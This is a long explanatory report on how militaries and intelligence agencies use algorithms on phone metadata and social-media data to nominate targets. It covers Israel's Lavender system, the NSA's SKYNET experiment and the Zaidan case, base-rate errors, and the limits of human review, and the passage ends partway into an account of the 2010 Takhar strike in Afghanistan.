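# Choosing Targets from Phone Data and Social Media: How Algorithms Flag People, How Often They Are Wrong, and What Human Review Can Catch

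## How phone records, messages and posts become a list of targets

Algorithmic target nomination is the use of software to search personal data (phone records, locations, intercepted messages and social media posts) for people an army, intelligence service or police force may want to act against. The action can be an air strike, an arrest, a deportation or closer surveillance. A nomination is only a proposal, and a human formally makes the decision. A report published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses the term "decision-support systems" for such computerised tools, whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions.

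Documented uses since about 2010 include the US National Security Agency's search for couriers in Pakistani phone records, Israel's scoring of the population of Gaza, the selection of people for detention in Xinjiang, and the screening of visa holders in the United States. The data and the stakes differ widely, but the steps are broadly similar, and errors can enter at each one.

### From a phone record to a nomination

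In February 2023, Col. Yoav, who headed data science and AI in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence service, described the sequence at a conference at Tel Aviv University. He said his staff start from known subgroups and calculate each one's close circle of personal contacts. They calculate features, "rank results and determine thresholds", as The Jerusalem Post quoted him, and use intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm. Classified platforms then locate the highest-ranked people.

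A phone network logs who called whom, when, for how long and through which mast, whether or not anyone listens to the call. This metadata takes little space to store and is easy to search. Content, meaning the words of a call, chat or post, takes more space and needs transcription and often translation. Collection can cover nearly everyone in a territory. The Israeli army was tracking over one million phones in Gaza in October 2023, according to press reports reviewed by the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch (2024). The local telecommunications ministry had earlier counted 1,041,198 active subscriptions in total.

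The records contain selectors (phone numbers, SIM and handset numbers), which somebody has to link to a person, usually by looking for identifiers that recur across data sets. Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, illustrate this with the hijackers of 11 September 2001. Abdulaziz al-Omari bought his plane ticket with Mohamed Atta's frequent-flyer number and the same Visa card and address as Atta, and the phone number on his reservation matched that of Atta and two other hijackers. An investigator who had one of the names could have used these links to find the others. The same technique also links flatmates, cousins and the customers of a shop that lends out its phone, so a link is only a reason to look further.

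The software compares people by features, which are numbers computed from their records, such as how many suspects a person has called or how often their SIM changed. Together, these features describe what analysts call a pattern of life, meaning a person's routine of movement and contact. Drawing on a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, Human Rights Watch lists several features that could raise suspicion, though none is an offence: social connections, membership of a chat group with a suspected militant, and repeated changes of phone or address.

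A model then combines the features into one score per person. People choose the threshold score at which someone is nominated as a target. According to reports that Human Rights Watch reviewed, army officers set it for Lavender, the Israeli system that scores Gaza's residents. A higher threshold misses more actual members of armed groups, while a lower one produces a longer list with more mistakes. An army that wants more targets can therefore get them by lowering the threshold, without any new intelligence.

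Human review comes between nomination and action. In a statement first published in June 2024 and since revised, the IDF (2024), Israel's military, describes review in stages: an intelligence analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF denies that its tools select targets on their own and says their output cannot be the sole basis for choosing a target. The statement does not include the number of suggestions that analysts or officers rejected.

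When software suggests a building or other object, the analyst has to check the suggestion against the sources behind it, and against additional information "to the extent additional sources are relevant". A reviewer who only rechecks the call records behind a high score will find the same pattern that produced the score. To catch a mistake, the reviewer generally needs information the software did not have, such as an informant's account or footage from a street camera. Whether a mistake that gets through can be repaired depends on the action taken. A police force can release a detainee, for example, and a consulate can reissue a visa.

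### Membership, identity and location

A strike on a person depends on whether the person belongs to the group, who is using a given phone, and where that user is now. Different tools often provide these pieces of information. In Gaza, Lavender rates how likely a person is to belong to the group. According to press reports, another tool, called "Where's Daddy?", alerts operators when someone already marked as a target enters a particular place, often a family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli army uses a tool with this function but could not confirm its other technical details.

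Who is using a phone is the easiest fact to lose track of, because once a database links a number to a name, it keeps showing that name. People in a war zone change numbers and handsets in a hurry, and their network access is intermittent. Human Rights Watch therefore does not consider a phone a reliable proxy for a person.

Phone location data can also be unreliable. The cell-tower method estimates a phone's position from the masts it can reach, so it becomes less accurate when masts are destroyed and people cannot charge their phones. Human Rights Watch judges that neither tower data nor a phone's GPS reading is accurate enough on its own for a precision attack. The Israeli army also used phone locations as a main source for its evacuation map, which divided Gaza into 620 blocks and coloured each by how many of its residents had left. A block could look empty when people were still there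 but their phones had no charge.

These errors compound. If each of the three answers were right nine times in ten, and the mistakes were independent, all three would be right together only about 73% of the time. Even a very good membership model can't correct a mistake about who is carrying the phone, such as when a man has borrowed his cousin's.

### Learning from a few known members

Jonas and Harper distinguish subject-based analysis, which follows links outward from known individuals, from pattern-based analysis, which searches everybody's data for statistical signs of a certain kind of person. The Israeli method combines the two. The IDF's *From Traffic Analysis to Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by three officers of Unit 8200's Data Analytics Center, describes a system in which users now supply samples of known objects belonging to terrorist cells instead of writing search rules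 by hand. The system then recommends other objects that behaved similarly, and the user marks the recommendations as good or bad to improve the next round.

Ordinary classifiers learn from examples of both kinds, such as messages that users marked as spam and messages they marked as wanted. An intelligence service has a short list of people it believes to be members, but everyone else is unlabelled because nobody has confirmed that they are not members. In Human Rights Watch's reading, the system in Col. Yoav's talk handles this with positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of machine learning for this situation. The organisation believes the system is Lavender or another tool with the same underlying technology.

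Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey of the field, explain why the situation is awkward. A person without a label may be a true negative, or may be a positive whom nobody has labelled. The data alone cannot tell these apart, so every method needs some assumption. The most common one is that the known members are a random draw from all members. Then a simple trick works: treat everyone off the list as a non-member, and train an ordinary classifier to predict who is on the list. If *c* is the share of all members who are on the list, then for a person with features *x*

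Pr(on the list | *x*) = *c* × Pr(member | *x*).

The classifier therefore ranks people in the right order, and dividing its output by *c* gives the probability of membership. Another family of methods finds the unlabelled people least like the known members, treats them as non-members, or "reliable negatives", and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. One variant mixes some known members, called "spies", into the unlabelled group and counts people as reliable negatives only if they score below every spy.

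Nobody knows *c*. Suppose the list has 100 names in a population of a million. There may be 200 members in all, of whom the service knows half, or 10,000, of whom it knows one in a hundred. Bekker and Davis point out that missing labels could mean either that members are rare or that the list omits most of them, and that telling which is true requires further assumptions about how members differ from non-members. If there are 200 members, a man to whom the classifier gives a 1% chance of being on the list has a 2% chance of being a member. If there are 10,000, he is certain to be one.

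The assumption that labelled cases are a random draw is also doubtful here. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) notes that labelled cases are often easier to obtain or more obviously positive. For an intelligence service, these would be the members who talked carelessly on the phone or belonged to a network already under surveillance. A model trained on them will tend to find more people like them and miss the more disciplined members. The paper also shows that a method can correct for this bias, even when the bias is unknown, if certain further assumptions hold.

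The labels themselves can also be wrong. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) states an assumption behind the standard theory, that an expert searching for members never labels a non-member as one. A list of suspects does not meet that condition. It may include people who share a member's name, people whom an informant denounced over a debt, and people who count as members only under a very wide definition. Human Rights Watch notes that the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups, and warns that such broad definitions would widen the system's output if they entered the training data. Feedback may not correct these errors, because a wrong recommendation that officers approve can return to the system as a confirmed example.

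The IDF officers say high-quality labelled data is one of their centre's great advantages, and report thousands of hours of labelling work. That work was for machine transcription and translation, where a second linguist can listen to the recording and correct the label. Labels for secret membership of an armed group can't be checked this way. There may also be very few confirmed cases. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, the NSA's SKYNET project worked from seven known terrorists.

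### What the error figures mean

"Error rate" can mean several things. The miss rate is the share of the target group's members whom the system fails to flag. The false positive rate is the share of non-members whom it flags. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who are not members, and precision is the share who are. These measures are related through the base rate, which is the share of the searched population that belongs to the group.

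Take a population of 1,000,000 with 1,000 true members, a base rate of 0.1%. The table works through two settings of the threshold.

| Setting | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Members missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% miss rate, 1% false positive rate | 900 | 9,990 | 100 | about 8% |
| 50% miss rate, 0.1% false positive rate | 500 | 999 | 500 | about 33% |

In general, with base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false positive rate *f*,

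precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

With the looser threshold, the system classifies almost 99% of the population correctly, but more than nine in ten of the people it flags are not members. (A program that flagged nobody would be right about 99.9% of the population.) The stricter threshold removes nine-tenths of the wrong flags but misses half the members, and two in three of the people it flags are still non-members. To reach 90% precision while missing only a tenth of the members, the system could wrongly flag only about 100 of the 999,000 non-members, a false positive rate near 0.01%.

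Human review improves these numbers less than one might expect. Suppose reviewers check the list produced by the looser threshold, keep every true member and remove nine of every ten people flagged wrongly, which would be a strong performance. The list would then hold 900 members and 999 non-members.

Press reports often confuse these error measures. For example, Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* calls Lavender's reported 10% error a "false positive rate". Taken strictly, that would mean about 100,000 people were wrongly flagged in northern Gaza alone, about three times the roughly 30,000 flagged names the article reports.

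The base-rate argument has a long history in the debate on counterterrorism. The Intercept's *The White House Asked Social Media Companies to Look for Terrorists* (2016) applied it to online posts, using the analogy of a medical test. If a million people are screened for a disease that only one of them has, a test that is wrong 1% of the time returns about 10,000 positives. Ten years earlier, Schneier (2006) had argued in *Data Mining for Terrorists* that data mining suits problems where a false alarm does little harm, such as when it leads to a phone call from a card company. Jonas and Harper make a similar point about marketing, where data mining improves response rates to bulk mailings by only single-digit percentages and still pays for itself. A wrongly chosen household only gets a leaflet. Harper (2007) told the US Senate that in terrorism cases, high false positive rates would expose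 law-abiding people to investigation on the basis of entirely lawful behaviour.

Taipale (2007), in testimony of the same date, objected that many of these critics misunderstood the technology, and that the choice between security and privacy was a false one. The objection is partly right. A wrong flag does little damage if it only leads an analyst to read a file sooner, and a competent service does not have to search a whole population without other leads. Suppose investigators first narrow the search to 5,000 people in contact with known members, and 500 of them are members themselves. The looser threshold would then produce 450 right flags and 45 wrong ones, a precision of about 91%. But this assumes that the false positive rate stays at 1%. It would probably rise, because members' relatives and neighbours share their contacts, their districts and often their chat groups, which makes them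 the non-members the software is most likely to confuse with members.

### Why the true rates are seldom known

The miss rate is the easiest of these quantities to estimate. A developer hides some known members, runs the system and counts how many it recovers. Bekker and Davis accept this procedure on the assumption that the known members are a random sample. Estimating precision from the same data also requires an estimate of the base rate, and the size of a clandestine group is usually disputed. A service can therefore report in good faith that its system finds most known members while having little idea how many non-members it flags.

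Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that many published algorithms are tuned on a validation set with confirmed negatives, which real users of the method lack by definition. No algorithm in their benchmark performed best on every data set and measure. A good published result is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm will perform well on a new population, and a service without confirmed negatives would have trouble noticing if it performed worse.

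A deeper problem is the lack of ground truth, an independent record of who really was a member. A card company can learn within minutes whether a flagged payment was fraud, because the customer answers the phone. For terrorism, The Intercept remarked, there was not even a good statistical database of people charged with related crimes. An intelligence service can estimate the false discovery rate by having analysts check a sample of flagged people. But the estimate is only as good as the analysts' information, which may be the same information the system used, and the check doesn't measure how many members fell below the threshold. After a strike, the person who knew best whether he was a member is dead. If the army then records him as a militant because the system flagged him, the flag is counted as correct and the measured precision goes up, whether or not he was one.

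Officers can also change the threshold from one week to the next, and commanders can widen or narrow the definition of a member. The software may change too. According to The Jerusalem Post, Col. Yoav said his unit updated its systems 150 times in ten days during the fighting of May 2021. An error rate measured at the start of those ten days may not have been accurate for the system in use at the end.

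People's behaviour changes during a war. Frequent changes of phone and address may distinguish a militant in peacetime, but when bombardment drives families from their homes, hundreds of thousands of civilians show the same pattern. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, consider it almost impossible to assemble a data set that captures every aspect of a military operating environment, and doubt that simulations can replace such a data set.

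### The case for automation

Relying on analysts alone also carries risks. Supporters of these systems first point to the volume of data. In the legal study *Algorithmic surveillance*, Murphy (2017) describes how collection outpaces the ability to process the data, and how officials and firms present better algorithms as the remedy. The IDF officers write that millions of data points reach their systems every day. Under the older methods, analysts picked out specific details from a few types of data and left the rest unexamined, so they could miss evidence that would have cleared a suspect as well as evidence against him.

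Human judgment also fails in ways that software might prevent. The IDF officers say analysts rely on intuition and rules of thumb for many of their choices about which database to search and how to filter the results, and that the results are often suboptimal. Jonas and Harper recount a stronger example, because it is on the public record. In March 2000 the CIA learned that Nawaf al-Hazmi, who had known links to al-Qaeda, had flown to Los Angeles, but it told neither the FBI nor the State Department. Al-Hazmi was listed in the San Diego phone book. When the FBI began looking for his companion Khalid al-Mihdhar in August 2001, it assigned the search to a single agent as a routine lead, with 30 days to open a case. Software that joined a watch list to visa, flight and address records could have flagged both men much earlier. Jonas and Harper draw a narrower lesson from this than the armies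 do. They favour tools that bring together information about specific suspects, but oppose prediction from patterns across a whole population.

Speed is the other attraction. Col. Yoav said his system takes seconds to find dangerous people from a list of people already incriminated, a task that once took hundreds of investigators weeks, according to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*. He said the new methods helped produce 200 new targets in the 2021 fighting. Col. Rotem Beshi, who commands the Israeli army's data unit Matzpen, told The Jerusalem Post that one of the unit's systems handled all the planning for attacks on Iran in the recent war, and that gathering some of the data for operational decisions used to take days.

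In its statement, the IDF also claims that its tools make analysis more precise and reduce the risk of error. That could well be true of a tool that puts every relevant source in front of an analyst, but the IDF does not compare error rates with and without the tools. Assaad and Dorsey find such promises reasonable on the surface, provided that engineers design and test the systems as rigorously as other equipment whose failure can kill. Judging from reports on Gaza, they conclude that this has not happened.

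Schneier wanted investigators to direct the computers, not the other way round. Sariel's 2021 book was more ambitious, judging by the passage from +972 Magazine in Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine 'Lavender' To Target Hamas*. The passage describes a "human bottleneck" both in finding new targets and in approving them. Software can speed up finding almost without limit, but approval is harder to speed up without weakening the check, especially because people tend to accept what a machine proposes (automation bias). At one hour per case, the 10,890 flags under the looser threshold above would take a single analyst more than five working years. An army that wants the list cleared within days has to find hundreds of analysts or spend much less than an hour on each name.

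## SKYNET: the NSA's search for couriers in Pakistani phone records

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that searched Pakistani phone records for people who travelled and used their phones like al-Qaeda couriers. Couriers mattered because they could lead to the men they served. The CIA had used calling patterns to track one courier to Osama bin Laden's hiding place in Pakistan.

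Nearly everything known about the program comes from two slide presentations that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked. The main one is the NSA's *SKYNET: Courier Detection via Machine Learning* (5 June 2012). The Intercept (2015) published both, and the NSA declined to answer its detailed questions about SKYNET. The error rates come from the NSA's own experiment, whose results its analysts called preliminary, and no public data exists to check them against.

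### Finding phones that behave alike

The analysts started from seven known courier phones, each a phone number paired with a SIM identity. To see whether metadata alone could reveal other phones that behaved similarly, they scanned about 55 million selectors, all those seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. They did not use call chaining, which follows links from a known number to the numbers it contacts. Call chaining would miss a disciplined courier who never calls a known militant, but he still has to travel.

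The companion presentation, the NSA's *SKYNET: Applying Advanced Cloud-based Behavior Analytics* (2015), describes the data and features in more detail. The call records came in bulk from major Pakistani telecom providers, though the slides do not explain how the agency obtained them. Analysts had a rough description, from surveillance targets themselves, of a courier's route between Waziristan and cities further east on particular days of the week. They used it to ask the software who had gone from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month, whom the traveller called on arrival, and who else was in the area at the time.

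Other features tracked low phone use, incoming calls only, frequent changes of SIM or handset, and frequent disconnection from the network. Some recorded overnight trips, airport visits, permanent moves and pairs of phones that travelled together. The machine-learning experiment used 80 features in all. One of the simplest counted the different mobile cells in which a phone appeared, and by this measure the couriers travelled more than typical Pakistani users.

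Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) lists social media activity among the factors SKYNET used, but the slides describe only phone metadata. The confusion may come from the phrase "social network", which the analysts used for a phone's pattern of contacts.

Each of these features also has ordinary explanations. A trader may go to Lahore every other week, and a labourer may own a phone mainly so that his family can reach him. One sample report, covering travel between Peshawar and Lahore in early November 2011, picked out a little-used phone with few contacts that handled only text messages and calls of zero duration. A courier might use a phone that way, but so might anyone who rings and hangs up to avoid paying for the call. The NSA hoped that combinations of features would separate couriers from such people where single features could not.

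### From one in five to eight in 100,000

For the first detector, the analysts averaged the features of the known couriers into a single typical profile, called a centroid, and scored every other phone by how close it came to that profile. To test the method, they built the profile from six of the seven couriers, checked how the seventh scored, and repeated this for each courier. For comparison, they used random Pakistani phones, which they assumed did not belong to couriers. This assumption does little harm when couriers are rare. If there were 1,000 among the 55 million, a random sample of 100,000 phones would include about two couriers' phones.

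Early experiments gave an equal error rate of 10–20%, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of couriers missed equals the share of other phones flagged. At that rate, a search of 55 million phones would produce 5.5 to 11 million false positives. Performance became "much worse" when the analysts restricted the comparison group to phones seen in Pakistan and not outside the Afghanistan–Pakistan region, and removed those belonging to the United States and its closest intelligence partners. The new group was closer to the population the NSA wanted to search, and the earlier, easier comparison had made the detector look better than it was.

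The analysts then used a random forest, a standard method that combines the votes of many decision trees. Each tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether a phone appeared in more than a certain number of cells. Each is built from a different random part of the data and features. A phone's score depends on how many trees classify it as a courier's. The analysts trained the forest on 100,000 random phones and the known couriers, again leaving out one courier each time. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the false positive rate fell to 0.18%.

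A later slide gives a rate of 0.008%, about 22 times lower. The analysts kept the same algorithm and type of features but added training examples. To find these, they searched a collection of intelligence reports called Anchory for a particular office code and the word "courier", and extracted the phone numbers. They kept only the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns in SmartTracker, an NSA tool for following phones.

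The table converts these rates to numbers of phones. The slides contain no estimate of how many of the 55 million belonged to couriers, so the last column assumes 1,000 only for the calculation.

| Detector | False alarm rate at a 50% miss rate | Phones wrongly flagged out of 55 million | Precision if there were 1,000 couriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid, all features | 20% | 11 million | about 0.005% |
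| Centroid, "outgoing" features only | 43% | about 24 million | about 0.002% |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 99,000 | about 0.5% |
| Random forest, known couriers and numbers from reports | 0.008% | 4,400 | about 10% |

At the lowest rate, the list would contain the phones of 500 couriers and 4,400 other phones, and it would omit another 500 couriers. If there were only 100 couriers, about 1% of the phones on the list would belong to couriers. Somewhat fewer people than phones would be affected, because some people carry more than one.

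These lists are hypothetical, because the slides do not show the NSA flagging everyone above the 50% threshold. When the analysts ran the classifiers on all 55 million phones, they ranked the phones and looked only at the top 100 and top 500, a much stricter cut-off. They had no record of who was really a courier, so they counted how many of these phones were already "tasked", meaning under surveillance. A random choice of 500 phones would have contained 0.64 tasked ones on average. The top 500 contained 5 when the forest was trained on the known couriers, and 21 when it was given the extra training data. The top 100 from the second forest contained 6, which the analysts presented as a 46-fold improvement over chance.

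The classifier had clearly found something in the data, but a tasked phone did not necessarily belong to a courier. The part of the list that The Intercept described included phones used by people supposedly affiliated with al-Qaeda or the Taliban, members of Pakistan's spy agency, and someone identified only as "Sikh Extremist". The presentation included no check of the other 479 phones in the top 500. Some of them may have belonged to couriers nobody had noticed yet, and the analysts said they had found many untasked phones with interesting travel patterns.

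### Patrick Ball's criticism of the test

The slides attracted limited attention until February 2016, when the technology site Ars Technica published an analysis that relied heavily on Patrick Ball, a data scientist and director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. Ball said there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that if the NSA had used the same records for both, its assessment of the model was "completely bullshit".

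A model can memorise its training examples, so testing it on the same examples shows little about how it will perform on new ones. According to the slides, the analysts held each courier out of the training data and then tried to find him, as Popular Science correctly reported in its account of the dispute. Nextgov's report that SKYNET did not appear to have been tested on new data at all is therefore wrong about the couriers.

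It is unclear from the slides whether the 100,000 random selectors used in training were the same phones as the 100,000 test selectors in the results. If they were, the forest had been trained to class all of them as non-couriers, and the false alarm rate on the rest of Pakistan would be higher than 0.18%, possibly much higher. Ball's conditional objection is therefore still reasonable for the random-phone half of the test.

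His point about the small number of couriers is stronger. A 50% miss rate among seven people means the test found three or four of them. By the usual statistical interval, that result is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 10% to 90%. The false alarm rate depends on the same few people, because the threshold is set at the score that misses half of them. One more or one fewer unusual courier could have changed the false alarm rate a lot. That rate, 0.008%, is also just eight phones in a sample of 100,000. Even if the threshold were exactly right, sampling error alone would put the number of false alarms among 55 million phones anywhere between roughly 1,900 and 8,700.

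Finding one held-out courier is also easier than the task the NSA faced. If the seven worked for the same network and used similar routes, the test measures how well the forest finds a courier after training on six of his colleagues. The slides label all seven as couriers of al-Qaeda's senior leadership, so the result may not hold for couriers of other groups. The team also tried several combinations of classifier and features on the same seven people and highlighted the best result, which tends to overstate how well the method would work on new cases.

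Another problem with the 0.008% figure is that the training numbers added for it were never confirmed as couriers' numbers. An intelligence report containing the word "courier" might also contain the numbers of the courier's brother, his landlord or the people he called. By keeping only numbers with interesting travel patterns, the analysts selected examples that already fitted their idea of a courier. It is unclear from the slides whether any of the added numbers also served as test cases. If they did, the forest would have found them easily, since the analysts had picked them for the behaviour it measured.

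The same doubt applies to the rise from 5 to 21 tasked phones. Numbers that appear in intelligence reports about couriers are more likely than others to be under surveillance. Unless the analysts removed those numbers before ranking the 55 million, some of the 21 could be phones the forest was trained on. One measure in the results table got worse when the analysts added the new numbers. The mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when the hidden couriers are nearer the very top of the list, fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14, so the extra data may have improved the middle of the ranking more than the top.

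Ball, whose remarks to Ars Technica were harsher, told SC Magazine that random forests were a good algorithm, but that the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate. Jim Treinen, a security researcher at the firm ProtectWise, also criticized the training data, saying that the small number of examples risked making the results too optimistic. The NSA team seems to have known that its evidence was thin. The analysts wrote on their closing slide that the high number of tasked phones was "hopefully" a sign that the detector worked in real use, and that much remained to be done.

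The slides suggest that the NSA could use phone metadata to rank some phones of interest at the top of a very long list, much more often than chance would. They do not establish that the agency could find half of Pakistan's couriers with only 4,400 false alarms.

### Ahmad Zaidan

To show what the scan could find, the analysts presented the highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. They identified its probable user as Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide showed his photograph and his number in a US database of suspected terrorists, and listed him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and an employee of Al Jazeera.

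Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed bin Laden several times, covered the wedding of bin Laden's son, and received taped messages from al-Qaeda for broadcast. In 2002 a man with a half-covered face handed him one tape, and in 2004 another arrived at his office gate in an envelope. Peter Bergen, a CNN analyst who had interviewed bin Laden in 1997, called him a first-class journalist and said that by this standard any reporter who spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect.

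A reporter covering militants has to do much of what a courier does. He travels between the cities and the border region, stays overnight, meets people who do not want to be found, and contacts someone when he arrives. Like a courier, he may also be the only link between people who cannot speak directly. In The Intercept's *Al Jazeera Journalist Responds to U.S. Labeling Him Al Qaeda* (2015), Zaidan called journalists a go-between for parties that are not talking to each other. Call records show the journey and the contact but not the interview that followed. Geoffrey King of the Committee to Protect Journalists said in a CPJ statement (2015) that journalists who move through many parts of society are particularly vulnerable to this kind of analysis, since anyone can fit a suspicious pattern in a large enough pool of data.

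SKYNET found that Zaidan's phone behaved like a courier's, which was probably true. The claim of membership came from people, or from a database that people had filled, rather than from the software. Zaidan already had a watch-list number, so The Intercept inferred that the government had an earlier file on him. The presentation does not explain why he was on the list. His phone number may even have been among those the analysts took from reports about couriers, in which case the high score would be no surprise.

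Watching Zaidan could also have had some intelligence value even if he belonged to no group. Letters that US forces recovered from bin Laden's compound show that al-Qaeda was comfortable dealing with him as a journalist. In May 2010, bin Laden warned his deputies that someone might be monitoring reporters without their knowledge, "especially Ahmad Zaydan of Al Jazeera", and that a tracking chip might be hidden in their belongings. A reporter can therefore be a useful lead to a hidden source, but the slide did not distinguish leads from members. Following reporters for this purpose also seriously harms journalism.

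This is also the only named case in which the documents show how analysts treated a result. His job, an innocent explanation for his score, was listed on the same slide, yet the analysts presented him as an example of what the program could do. An existing label and a high score can appear to confirm each other even when both come from the same contacts with militants.

In the companion slides, a "human in the loop" was to evaluate travel reports, add value to them and set priorities. The analyst looked for common meeting places, identified the phones present during a meeting, checked them for shared contacts and handsets, and repeated the search with the new numbers. These steps could reveal a real network, but most rely on the same kind of data as the original score. The slides give no count of the phones that analysts examined and cleared.

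### Whether the scores led to strikes

Ars Technica claimed in its headline that SKYNET "may be killing thousands of innocent people". Many readers took this to mean that the United States was using an algorithm to choose whom to kill with drones. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, had said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and other leaked documents described the use of phone data and tracking in drone strikes. The United States did carry out strikes on phones it had located, and the best-documented examples are from Afghanistan. It was therefore reasonable to ask whether SKYNET's scores were used in the same process.

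No published document shows that SKYNET's results led to strikes. The slides use "task" to mean putting a phone of interest under surveillance, and none of them describes a strike. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that Martin Robbins, writing in The Guardian, questioned whether and how SKYNET's results had entered targeting decisions. Gerwitz (2016), in *Bureaucratic Agency*, a blog post on the dispute, summarised The Guardian's reply in more detail. It said that sifting large data sets for candidates was normal practice, that the people found were leads for tracking an organisation's activity, and that the program was an experiment that was not yet operational when the analysts wrote the slides.

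The death toll also suggests that being flagged did not automatically lead to a strike. Popular Science reported that US drone strikes had killed 3,994 people in Pakistan since 2004. The 0.18% rate would have produced 99,000 false alarms, about 25 times as many, so the United States cannot have been striking everyone above that threshold. The death count also begins eight years before the June 2012 presentation, when SKYNET was still an experiment, so many of the deaths cannot be attributed to it.

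This evidence does not rule out that a SKYNET score contributed to a death. No public record shows whether the program became operational after 2012 or the agency abandoned it. A high score could have led to surveillance, then to a report, and then to a nomination for a strike. Just Security thought it unlikely that SKYNET chose targets alone, and more likely that analysts and commanders used metadata analysis as one of several sources. That would make an error harder to see, because by the time a commander considers the case, the person's file may show only an established suspicion and not the score behind it. Just Security also pointed out that membership of a suspect network, the kind of result SKYNET produced, is not enough on its own to make a person a lawful target.

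Gerwitz objected to the headline for a different reason. He argued that blaming the algorithm attributes too much agency to the machine and suggests that better software would solve the problem, when officials make the decisions that matter. This is fair about strikes, but it gives too little weight to the quality of the analysis. If officials rely on a list that is mostly wrong, they will make worse decisions however carefully they follow the procedure.

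Zaidan sued in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, he alleged that his identification by SKYNET had put him on the "Kill List", the colloquial name for the US list of people approved for killing or capture. The court ruled in 2018 that he could not proceed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018), the judge accepted that he could cite the leaked document but was not persuaded that everyone in an intelligence database was also on the list, and so found his fear too speculative to count as an injury.

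The judge let part of the claim by the other plaintiff, Bilal Abdul Kareem, proceed. Kareem, an American journalist, said he had survived five aerial attacks in Syria within three months. An appeals court later dismissed that claim too for lack of standing (Klehm, 2021, *D.C. Circuit Dismisses "Kill List" Case for Lack of Standing*). Because both men lost on whether they could sue at all, the government never had to explain in court how it used SKYNET's results.

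## Afghanistan: strikes aimed at a phone

In Afghanistan, US forces located phones that they associated with wanted men and struck those locations. In the best-documented case, they had picked the man from a detainee's information, without scoring the population as SKYNET did. They made their error afterwards, when they assumed that the person carrying the phone was the man they wanted.

### From a SIM card to a name

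The tracking system, code-named GILGAMESH, used a device on a drone that imitated a mobile-phone mast. According to The Intercept's *A Visual Glossary*, the device forced a target's phone to connect, and operators triangulated the phone's position from its signals. A separate watch list, which The Intercept published from leaked documents, linked the codes of SIM cards and handsets to particular people. The device therefore located a SIM card, and the name came from the list.

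The name linked to a phone can be wrong for ordinary reasons. A man may lend his phone to his brother or leave it at home with his mother. Two people may have similar names, or an analyst may have linked the number to the wrong person from the start. More accurate tracking corrects none of these mistakes, and if the wrong man is carrying the phone, it makes the missile more likely to hit him.

Insurgents who know about the tracking also exchange SIM cards. Schneier notes in *Everything We Know About How the NSA Tracks People's Physical Location* that the system fails when a target switches his phone off or often swaps SIM cards. Analysts may miss a swap and keep following a number after it has changed hands, or expect swaps and infer one that never happened.

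Drone crews called it a "touchdown" when a strike or raid neutralised the target's phone, and a "jackpot" when it neutralised the target himself.

The Intercept's *The NSA's Secret Role in the U.S. Assassination Program* (2014) relied on a former drone operator for the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC), which ran the military's manhunts. He said commanders often ordered strikes based on a phone's activity and location, without using informants or operatives on the ground to confirm the target's identity. The NSA's tracking unit, Geo Cell, had the motto "We Track 'Em, You Whack 'Em". According to the blog Geographical Imaginations' summary of his account, the unit sometimes helped with strikes without knowing whether the person holding the phone was the target. The operator also said the method had killed both senior militants and innocent people.

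Another unnamed source, who gave The Intercept the documents it published in 2015, said it was "stunning" how often analysts attributed selectors to the wrong people. According to the source, analysts would learn months or years later that the phone they had been following belonged to the target's mother. Recollections like these don't give an error rate, but one strike is an unusually detailed example of the mistake they describe.

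### The Takhar strike

On 2 September 2010, US aircraft attacked a convoy in Rustaq, a district of Takhar province in northern Afghanistan, and killed ten people. ISAF, the NATO-led force in the country, announced a precision strike on a senior member of the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan (IMU), an armed group allied with al-Qaeda. ISAF believed he was also deputy governor of Takhar in the Taliban's parallel "shadow" administration. In its press release, reproduced in *Reconstructie aanval in Takhar met burgerdoden van 2 September 2010* (2011), ISAF estimated that eight to twelve insurgents were dead or injured. Local people said the convoy was campaigning for Abdul Wahid Khorasani, a parliamentary candidate, who was wounded.

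ISAF said its target was Muhammad Amin. The most prominent person killed was Zabet Amanullah, the candidate's uncle. ISAF said Amin and Amanullah were the same man.

In *The Takhar attack*, a report for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, Clark (2011) concluded that they were two men and that the strike had killed the wrong one. She had interviewed survivors, witnesses, police, senior Afghan officials and senior officers of the Special Forces unit responsible. Her report records the officers' reasoning, and emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011) quotes the main passages.

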